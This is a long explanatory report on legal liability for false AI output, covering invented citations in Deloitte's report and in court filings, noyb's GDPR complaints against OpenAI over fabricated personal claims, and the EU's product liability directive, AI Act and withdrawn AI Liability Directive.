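Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, compared Deloitte's original report with the corrected version. Deloitte had deleted a dozen references to two works that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, never wrote. It had also deleted a made-up quotation that the original attributed to two nonexistent paragraphs of a court judgment on automated welfare debts.

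In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) said that staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool shortly before delivering the report. They had asked the tools to write a shorter summary of the court case and complete the citations in the right style. Staff had supplied the full list of sources with the draft citations, so checking the output against that list could have exposed any work that was not on it. Deloitte said trained staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

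The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI only to analyse computer code. Tania Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the department, wrote that Deloitte had blamed the errors on poorly transcribed references and had never told the department that AI was the cause. She demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that the department later confirmed a refund of more than A$97,000.

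Deloitte therefore refunded about 22 per cent of the contract's value. Taxpayers paid the remaining A$342,000 or so for a report that Deloitte had to correct in September 2025. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. Senator Barbara Pocock called for a full refund, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised in a letter of 14 October 2025 and accepted responsibility for the failure to follow proper review processes. Nothing in the published correspondence suggests that OpenAI, whose models Deloitte had used, contributed anything.

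Whether the department got what it paid for depends on the rest of the report. Rudge argued that its recommendations could no longer be trusted, because the corrected version disclosed that AI was part of the core analysis. But the AI it disclosed was the approved tool for analysing code, while Deloitte said in its letter that the false references came from the tools its staff had used for summarising and formatting. The invented references are strong evidence of a poor final check but weaker evidence that the code analysis was wrong. The department kept the recommendations.

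Other professions have the same problem. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reported AI hallucinations in a publication by KPMG, one of Deloitte's main competitors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Few readers of a scientific paper have as strong a reason to check its references as a lawyer has to look up every case an opponent cites.

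### Why the person who signs the work answers for it

Judges and clients rely on professionals partly so they don't have to repeat the research themselves. LoDuca never used ChatGPT, but Castel punished him because, by signing, he had assured the court that someone had made a proper inquiry. The government likewise hired Deloitte for independent assurance. A professional who passes on unchecked output leaves out part of the service the client is paying for.

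Checking a citation is also cheap, which matters under Learned Hand's test of whether a precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose a brief contains 20 citations and a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour needs one minute to look up each. The burden, *B*, is $100. If the tool invents one citation in 50, independently of the others, the chance that the brief contains at least one is

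*P* = 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

If the opponent's wasted hours, the court's time and the damage to the client's case add up to a loss, *L*, of $5,000, the expected loss is about $1,660, more than 16 times the cost of the check. Looking up citations is worthwhile unless the tool invents fewer than about one in a thousand. Software could reduce the burden further. Charlotin sells such a checker, which gives him a commercial interest in the problem he documents.

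A lookup shows only that a case exists. Reading the relevant passages might take ten minutes per citation, or $1,000 in all, which is still less than the expected loss. If only one citation in 200 were invented, the expected loss would fall to about $477, less than the cost of the reading. Lawyers would still need to read the passages, because a real case may not support the argument. Deloitte's report also appears to have cited a real article, under the wrong title, in support of a position that the article opposed.

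### A patient with the same chatbot

The test can give a different answer for someone without professional training. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood-pressure tablets, and it wrongly tells her that the combination is safe. A doctor's appointment would have cost her $200 in fees and lost pay. If such answers lead to serious harm once in 1,000 times, and the harm costs $100,000, the expected loss is $100. By this test she was not careless in relying on the answer. (The numbers are again invented.)

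The result depends on her circumstances. If a pharmacist would have answered the question in a five-minute phone call, she should have called. She should also have seen a doctor if the possible harm was ten times greater. But she may be unable to judge the probability or the harm, which is why she asked. Unlike a lawyer, who has a list of citations and a database to check them against, the patient has only a fluent answer that looks complete.

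The developer's calculation is different because one precaution protects many people. If a million users ask similar questions in a year, the same assumptions imply 1,000 serious injuries, costing $100 million in total. Suppose the developer could prevent a tenth of them by spending $5 million on pharmacists to test and correct the system's answers. This would avoid $10 million in harm, so the test would require the developer to spend the money, even though it did not require the patient to spend $200.

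People who represent themselves in court fall between the lawyer and the patient. They can look up a case but may not know where to look or how to understand what they find. Courts still make them bear some of the consequences. Eight days before the *Mata* sanctions, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented claimant's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's fees and costs over invented cases, according to Charlotin's database. Pfefferkorn calls it "a scandal" that free and cheap tools have misled so many people who can't afford a lawyer. A developer could reduce these errors for all of them by having its chatbot look up each case before citing it.

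### What the sellers promised

Pfefferkorn accepts that lawyers are responsible for every word they file, but argues that companies selling AI tools must not oversell them or hide their faults. Her argument is strongest for products designed for legal research, because a lawyer who pays for one has more reason to expect real cases than Schwartz had. He used a general chatbot that he had heard about from the press and his family.

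Varun Magesh and colleagues tested that expectation in *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study published in 2025. Before testing, they wrote 202 legal questions, including ordinary research questions, questions about particular courts or recent changes in the law, and questions with a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so their count covers more than invented cases.

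UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the specialist tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of the questions. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI were at the lower end, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, was at the upper end. GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, hallucinated on 43 per cent. Retrieval from real legal documents therefore helped considerably, but not enough to justify advertising the tools as free of hallucinations. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of the questions.

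Thomson Reuters objected to an early version of the study, which had tested Ask Practical Law AI on questions better suited to Westlaw. The researchers said the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool did worse. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90 per cent accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. That may be true, since the Stanford questions were deliberately difficult, but outsiders could not check it. LexisNexis said it had promised only that its linked citations would lead to real documents, not that every answer would be correct, a distinction a hurried lawyer could easily miss in an advertisement.

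The companies have since changed their products and the models behind them, so these rates do not describe the tools on sale in late 2026. But in *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and a federal appeals court warned that risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", Vaquill reports. Charlotin compared vendors' past and present advertising and found that most vendors had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

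A court can punish a lawyer for signing a false filing without deciding whether the AI tool's seller misled them. The lawyer could separately sue the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation, although the terms of sale may limit that claim. The seller would answer that lawyers know they must verify their sources. But under the American Bar Association's guidance, the amount of checking needed depends partly on the tool. A company that advertises its product as needing less checking therefore influences how much checking its customers consider reasonable, and has a weak case for leaving them with the whole loss.

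## The European privacy complaints against OpenAI over false personal data

A chatbot composes a new answer each time, so people who discover that it is making false claims about them have no document to correct, unlike lawyers, who can withdraw a filing that cites an invented case. The Vienna privacy group noyb has nevertheless filed two complaints asking regulators to make OpenAI fix its system.

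Both complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. It protects only individuals, so the Munich publishers could not have used it against Google. An individual who wants a correction doesn't have to show that anyone else read the falsehood or that the company was careless, but a regulator must find intent or negligence before imposing a fine.

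### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for this person when it could have declined to answer. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and to disclose what data it held about him and where it came from. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about him. OpenAI also argued that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". In June 2024 it sent a further reply about his data, which noyb considered incomplete, according to the case history in noyb's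 *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

### A murder conviction that never happened

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. The answer described him as a father from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime.

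In its complaint, noyb (2025) points out that ChatGPT got Holmen's home town and the number of his sons right, and came close to the age gap between them. These details would make the story more convincing to a neighbour, but they don't show how the story arose, because ChatGPT might have learned them in training, guessed them, or taken them from Holmen's other prompts. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and other sources and found no real case behind the story.

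In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen says that "some think that there is no smoke without fire". His complaint does not allege that anyone else had received the answer, which would seriously weaken a defamation suit. When he contacted OpenAI, he got what noyb calls a template answer. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, fine-tune its model, restrict its use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and pay a fine.

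### The rights, and the company that owes them

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Articles 16 and 17 let individuals demand correction and, in certain circumstances, erasure. Article 15 gives them access to their data and to any available information about its source. Article 15 is hard to satisfy with a language model, which normally cannot identify the documents behind a statement.

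OpenAI trains the models and runs ChatGPT, so it has little basis for denying that it is a controller. An employer that used ChatGPT to investigate job applicants would also be a controller for that use. It has been harder to determine which OpenAI company to complain about, and this affects which country's authority takes charge. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company based in one European country deals mainly with that country's authority, even over complaints from other European countries.

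OpenAI says its Irish subsidiary has provided ChatGPT to European users since 15 February 2024. In Holmen's complaint, noyb argued that the American company still made the real decisions. Noyb had found only 22 Dublin employees on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer support. Its argument about who controlled the model was reasonable but did not keep the case in Norway. According to noyb, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025.

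### No entry to correct

A bank that has recorded a customer's birthday wrongly can find the entry and change it. With a chatbot, information about a person may be in the training text, in the model's parameters or only in an answer, and each requires a different kind of correction.

A Dutch complaint concerned a June 2023 request for a copy of all the personal data OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI eventually explained that the training text was not organised by person and had no index like a search engine's, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025). The company could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this would not find everything about the person. It found no match for the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training.

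The complainant had objected to an earlier reply but did not respond when the DPC asked whether the matter was now settled. The DPC therefore closed the case without ruling on whether OpenAI had searched adequately.

A company can build an index of its training data, as the Allen Institute did for OLMoTrace. Searching it for a name would miss passages that describe someone without naming them, and would return passages about other people with the same name. The search would still give people like Schrems more information than OpenAI did, although an index that made everyone's data easier to find would also carry privacy risks.

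Even a perfect search might find nothing false about Holmen. The model may have learned the usual form of crime reports and attached it to a name it knew little about. There may be no single stored claim to replace, as with the three different birthdays that another model gave Adam Kalai.

A developer has to correct such a model by changing how likely it is to give each answer. Suppose fine-tuning reduced the chance of the murder story from one in ten to one in a thousand (both figures are invented). If 5,000 people then asked about Holmen, about five would still get the story. When a bank corrects a record, every employee sees the corrected version.

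### What each remedy can do

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, questioned OpenAI about corrections at a hearing on 11 April 2024. OpenAI said it trained the model further to correct a specific error where possible, and otherwise filtered the information out of the model's answers, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). When someone requested erasure, OpenAI said, it kept the data out of ChatGPT's answers and future training. According to Schrems's complaint, filed 18 days after the hearing, OpenAI had told him that correction was impossible. The two accounts are compatible if his birthday was one of the errors that further training could not fix, but noyb's account does not explain why it would be.

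| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a saved conversation | That copy of the false claim | The model's ability to produce it again |
| Blocking a name | Most answers about the person | Answers that identify them without the name; it also blocks true information and namesakes |
| Filtering one claim | Recognisable versions of a known falsehood | Rewordings, new falsehoods and the underlying model |
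| Adding web search | Errors that a reliable page would correct | Mix-ups between people, and answers given without a search |
| Fine-tuning | The likelihood of a known falsehood | Some chance of repetition, and other falsehoods |
| Removing data and retraining | Errors learned from that data | Inventions that no document contained |

The right choice depends on the person and the error. Blocking Schrems's name would withhold a lot of legitimate information about a public figure because of one wrong date. A narrower filter could remove only the date of birth from answers about him. It might miss some wordings, but OpenAI seems to have options besides leaving the error or removing Schrems altogether.

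ChatGPT's new web search probably helps Holmen. In his complaint, noyb accepted that it might make the story less likely to recur, though the original conversation remained. But in the Aachen case, search did not prevent Google's system from attaching the German doctor's name to another man's conviction. Retraining would be expensive and might achieve nothing for Holmen, since noyb found no article that OpenAI could remove.

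Removing personal data can also make a model guess more. OpenAI told the Garante that its models learned only from information that appeared several times on the web, which reduced the processing of data about ordinary people. That protects privacy, but a model trained on less data about someone will make fewer false claims only if it also declines to answer more often. According to the Garante's decision, OpenAI had said in November 2023 that its models refused requests for private or sensitive information about anyone except public figures. Nine months later, ChatGPT answered a simple question about Holmen by falsely saying he had been convicted of murder. For questions about private individuals, the most useful safeguard would be for the model to decline to answer unless a search finds a reliable source about the right person.

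### Must a company stop if it cannot comply?

When noyb filed Schrems's complaint, its lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that a system without accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". Her argument has a sound basis because the GDPR does not exempt companies that choose a technology unable to meet its requirements. If it did, a company could avoid the duty to correct data by building a system that made correction difficult.

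Taken literally, though, her position would stop chatbots from answering questions about prime ministers as well as private citizens, since no current model is free of error. Article 5 requires reasonable steps, and accuracy under it depends on the purpose of the processing. OpenAI relied on that purpose in Italy, saying that ChatGPT was not meant to be a source of accurate information and that it warned users of possible errors. It also said it was improving accuracy to make the answers more useful, but more accurate answers are more useful largely because people rely on them.

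A taskforce of European data protection authorities issued a report in May 2024, whose views Mondaq describes as preliminary. According to the Garante's summary, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processed data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate facts. But because users were likely to take the answers as accurate, OpenAI had to explain how unreliable they could be. Such warnings did not release it from the duty of accuracy.

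On this reading, a false answer does not automatically prove a breach, and a regulator has to ask which further steps were reasonable. The regulator could reasonably demand more precautions before a system accuses a private person of murder than before it gives a celebrity's birthday. If OpenAI could not make such accusations reliable, it could still block them without shutting down ChatGPT or refusing every question about a person.

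### Whether the model contains personal data

OpenAI also told the Garante that its model was a set of numbers and code that predicts the next word, not a database. It argued that personal data counted as "dematerialised" once converted into tokens for training. The description of the model is broadly right, but converting data into tokens does not settle the legal question, because software can turn tokens back into text.

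Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data, but that people could still exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set a stricter test. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting that data or obtaining it through queries, and authorities must assess this case by case.

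OpenAI cannot fully answer Holmen's complaint with either view. The false statement that he murdered his children is information about an identifiable person as soon as ChatGPT produces it, whether or not the model had stored it. False information can be personal data too, since otherwise the right to correct personal data would have little use. If the model contains no personal data, OpenAI has a better argument against having to retrain it, but the company still has to deal with the output.

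### Italy's fine, and the court that annulled it

The Garante was the first of these authorities to act. In March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT gave false information about individuals. It lifted the ban in April on several conditions, including that OpenAI provide a tool for people to have false data corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI provided a form for objections and erasure, and said it was still researching how to correct false data.

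In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to notify it of a data breach, lacking a documented legal basis for training, informing the public poorly, lacking age checks, and running an inadequate publicity campaign. The fine did not cover false answers. The Garante had charged OpenAI with inaccuracy, but considered this a continuing violation and sent that part of the case to Ireland, where OpenAI by then had its European base.

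On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the whole decision. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before OpenAI's Irish subsidiary gained recognition in February 2024. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla held that the entire case should have moved to Ireland then, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision. She reasoned that a regulator's authority should not depend on first deciding whether a violation had ended. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the judgment does not clear the company.

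The fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) calls the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around a product's launch. Under the court's approach, a company already under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office in another EU country. The Irish authority could in principle pursue the same violations, but Italy's investigation would then have led to no penalty more than three years after the ban.

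### Two complaints waiting in Ireland

Schrems's complaint has also moved towards Ireland. Austria's authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not its responsibility alone, and the DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. It was still pending in about October 2026, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, and Holmen's was still pending about a month later. The DPC has both complaints and the inaccuracy charge from Italy. A serious breach of the accuracy principle can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To receive compensation, Holmen would have to bring a separate claim and prove that the false story harmed him.

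## The EU's product liability directive and AI Act

Holmen would have to seek compensation under data protection or national law, because the EU's new rules on defective products don't cover harm to a reputation. The rules are generous to people who are injured, because they make developers strictly liable for defects. Member states must write the rules, set out in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive was first due to cover products that companies place on the market after that date, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December.

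A chatbot already on the market by then stays under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. But a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software update can be a substantial modification. A developer that replaces the model behind its chatbot may therefore bring the chatbot under the new rules.

### Software as a product, and what makes it defective

The new directive lists software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Recital 13, one of the introductory paragraphs that help judges interpret the law, treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its supplier is not acting commercially.

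A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider how the company presented the product, how people can be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs software capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Careful testing is not a defence in itself, because defectiveness depends on the product and not on the company's conduct.

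Warnings would protect a developer much less than they protected OpenAI in Georgia. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes use by people whose concentration lapses. A rival's better model is weaker evidence than it might be in a negligence case, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) is the most detailed analysis of how these rules apply to chatbots. It explains that a claimant can show that software is defective from how it behaves, without finding a mistake in the code. But harm alone doesn't prove a defect, because people are not entitled to expect perfect software. Judges must decide how many errors are too many, and lawyers disagree on whether judges may weigh the cost of a safer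 design.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Hallucination is too well documented for this defence to work for false claims in general, though a developer might try it for an unusual kind of error.

### Who can claim, and from whom

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Someone with a covered injury can also recover resulting financial losses such as lost income, and national law cannot cap the total. The directive does not cover financial loss without such harm, or invasions of privacy.

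The injured person can sue the company that developed the product and any company that presents it as its own. Suppose an insurer puts its brand on a health chatbot that runs on another firm's model. The insurer counts as the chatbot's manufacturer, and the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model injures a patient, the patient can collect full compensation from either company. The companies' contract may decide which of them finally pays, but it can't reduce what they owe the patient. Bertuzzi (2024) notes in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* that the developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from how the other company integrated the model.

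If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A deployer that merely uses someone else's software to provide a service is generally not liable under the directive. In the European Law Institute's example, a hospital's AI system misses a cancer. The developer faces product liability, while the hospital is responsible for its medical care under other rules.

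### When nobody can explain the answer

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, mostly from records that the company holds.

Under the directive, if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. A patient who was told the wrong dose by an AI system might ask for the system's error rate on medical questions and for earlier complaints about similar answers. The company can also request evidence from the claimant, such as the complete conversation. If the company fails to disclose required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

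The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. A chatbot that recommends a hundred tablets instead of one might count as an obvious malfunction, but one that recommends a dose that only recently became outdated probably would not. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.

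A further presumption helps claimants in cases involving complex technology. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. Recital 48 mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. They must argue that proof is too difficult, but they don't have to prove that difficulty or explain which features of the system cause it.

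Suppose the company's logs confirm that the chatbot gave a patient a dangerous dose but don't show why. An expert puts the same question to the same version of the chatbot 200 times and gets a dangerous dose in 12 answers (both figures are invented). Nobody can explain those 12 answers, but they suggest that the fault lies in the system rather than in anything unusual about the patient's conversation. The court could then presume a defect. The developer could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the patient had pasted in a document containing the wrong dose. If the cause remains unknown, the developer loses on that point, whereas under the ordinary rules the patient would.

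These rules help less if nobody kept a record of the answer. A company has to disclose only the evidence it has, and the lack of a logging function leads to a presumption that the product is defective only if the law required one. The AI Act requires one for high-risk systems, but most chatbots are not classed as high-risk.

### A newspaper or a piece of software?

On 31 December 2016 the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product. It treated the advice as a service and the printed paper as merely its medium. The reader could still bring other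 claims, such as one based on fault.

AI companies might use this ruling, as Bertuzzi predicted, to argue that their systems' answers are information too. Recital 13 supports this argument because it excludes information from the definition of a product and makes no exception for text written by a machine. Whether a chatbot or a herbalist wrote the horseradish column, the reader would be hurt by following written advice, so it would be odd if only the chatbot's version led to strict liability.

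The opposing argument is that a chatbot's main function is to compose answers, so a dangerous answer is a failure of the software itself, whereas the newspaper was sound as a printed object whatever the column advised. The developer can test for such failures and reduce them for every user. The directive also covers some information: under Recital 17, the traffic data that a navigation system receives is part of the product, so false data could make the system defective.

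The European Law Institute proposes to distinguish between information that a system displays and information that it generates. If a social media platform shows somebody's horseradish recipe unchanged, including a wrong treatment time, the platform should be protected from liability, as the newspaper was. If the platform's AI composes a recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the platform should be liable. It should also be liable if a badly trained algorithm shows only the wrong recipe when correct ones were available.

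This reading is more convincing for answers that a model composes, and it resembles the Munich court's distinction between what websites had published and what Google's system added. Like the German rulings, it does not settle who is responsible when a chatbot accurately paraphrases a false web page.

The directive also excludes pure services, so a claimant must show that the company supplied software for people to use, rather than only using software to serve them. The Institute would ask who chooses the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the input and who checks the output. With ChatGPT, the user largely does all four. AI Overviews are harder to classify, because users type the search and read the result but Google decides when to run the AI. Even if an overview is a service, Google might be liable as the manufacturer of software it developed for its own use. The Institute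 calls its view tentative, and the Court of Justice will ultimately decide.

### A wrong dose, an invented crime and a wrong fare

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and he ends up in hospital. The directive covers his injury and his lost wages. If the court accepts that the chatbot is a product, he can use the disclosure rules and the presumptions to prove his case. The developer may object that the man chose to take the tablets, and national law decides whether that breaks the causal link. A court could also reduce his compensation if he carelessly ignored the leaflet in the packet. If a nurse had relied on the chatbot and given him the tablets, her carelessness would not reduce what the developer owed him.

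A claim over the invented murder conviction would fail at an earlier stage. Even if ChatGPT was defective, damage to Holmen's reputation is not on the directive's list of damage that can be compensated. Diagnosed depression could qualify, even if he had not used the chatbot himself. But he would need medical evidence, and fear of the kind Starbuck describes would not be enough without it. He would also have to persuade the court that the safety people can expect from software includes protection from false accusations.

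Moffatt's claim over the bereavement fare would fail too, because the chatbot's answer caused only a financial loss. The directive leaves other claims under national law intact, so passengers in the EU could still sue an airline for breach of contract or under rules on misleading statements. Most known disputes over false AI statements concern reputation or money, and the directive would have changed few of the outcomes.

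### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it does not give people harmed by false claims a right to compensation. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as tools that sort job applications or score borrowers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Providers must make these systems appropriately accurate and state the level of accuracy in the instructions. They must also prepare technical documentation and ensure the systems can keep logs. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

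The AI Act does not classify an ordinary chatbot as high-risk, so it sets no general standard of accuracy for the chatbot's answers. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose. A tool that helps judges research the law can be high-risk, while one that helps lawyers write a brief generally is not, even if both cite cases that don't exist.

Developers of general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots, have separate duties. They must document the model for regulators, explain its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content. The summary describes the main sources of data, but MacIsaac could not use it to check whether they included a particular article about his namesake. The information given to other companies could be more useful in court. Bertuzzi suggests that if a developer fails to disclose relevant limits,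 a judge might presume that its model is defective, but would first have to treat the duty to disclose them as a product safety requirement.

The definition of a provider quoted in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) includes any company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. An airline that commissions its own chatbot may therefore be both a provider and a deployer.

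Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants becomes responsible for the system's accuracy, including any false statement it makes about an applicant's criminal record.

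The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026. The table's dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended article on timing.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, information for companies building on the model, and the public training summary | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
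| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Providers of chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Accuracy, instructions, documentation and logs | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Following instructions, supervision and keeping logs | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Taking on a provider's duties under Article 25 | Companies that rebrand, modify or repurpose systems | The same dates |

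One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026.

The postponement also weakens the product liability directive for now, because a claimant injured by a high-risk system cannot yet obtain a presumption of defect by showing a breach of the AI Act's accuracy or logging rules. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine is already in force, but it offers little protection against false claims, because a reader who knows that a machine wrote an answer may still not know whether it is true.

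### The liability law that the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let each country decide which kinds of harm to compensate, so it could have covered some of the reputational and financial losses that the product liability directive excludes.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose technical documents even before a claimant sued, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It would also have created a presumption that the defendant's negligence caused the AI's output. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the three conditions for this presumption: the defendant had broken a relevant legal duty, its negligence was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the output had led to the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would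 have applied only if the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose a European solar company lost customers over an invented lawsuit, as Wolf River says it did. The solar company would still have had to prove that the search company was careless and that the false summary drove customers away. But it might not have had to prove that a missing check produced the summary, a step hidden inside the AI system.

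Even that help was uncertain, because Recital 15 of the proposal excluded damage "caused by a human assessment" when the AI had only supplied information or advice. A search company could have argued that the customers made their own assessment when they read the summary and cancelled. Verfassungsblog suggests that courts could have avoided this result where the AI had substantially shaped the person's decision. The proposal also left national law to define fault, so claimants in different countries would still have had to prove different things.

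The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The European Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", as Kroet (2025) reported. The announcement came shortly after US vice-president JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. His criticism may have influenced the Commission, but Verfassungsblog points out that the proposal was already in trouble. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

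Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The criticism is fair, because the proposal let each member state define fault. But withdrawing it did not unify those national rules, and it left claimants without the common rules on evidence it would have added.

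## Proposals for dividing the cost and preventing the errors

Easier rules of evidence, such as those the EU withdrew, help claimants prove fault but leave open whether the developer or the deployer should pay. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use an economic model to examine how each liability rule would change what the two parties do. Other proposals would require companies to block specific claims, keep better records or publish their error rates, or would rely on insurers to press for safer products.

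### When it helps to make the deployer pay

The model has two players, a developer and a deployer. The deployer is an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who uses the AI at work. The expert chooses between a safe option, such as a standard drug or an out-of-court settlement, and a risky one, such as surgery or a trial. The safe option is worth nothing and harms nobody. The risky one benefits the expert by *V*, but with probability *q* it also harms the client by *H* and damages the expert's reputation by *d*.

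The developer first decides how much to spend on accuracy and what to charge. The expert sees the price but not the spending, and decides whether to buy. The AI then recommends an option. With probability *p*, its accuracy, it has sound information and its recommendation is right. Otherwise it hallucinates and is right half the time by luck. Before acting, the expert can pay *k* for a check that exposes a hallucination with probability *m*.

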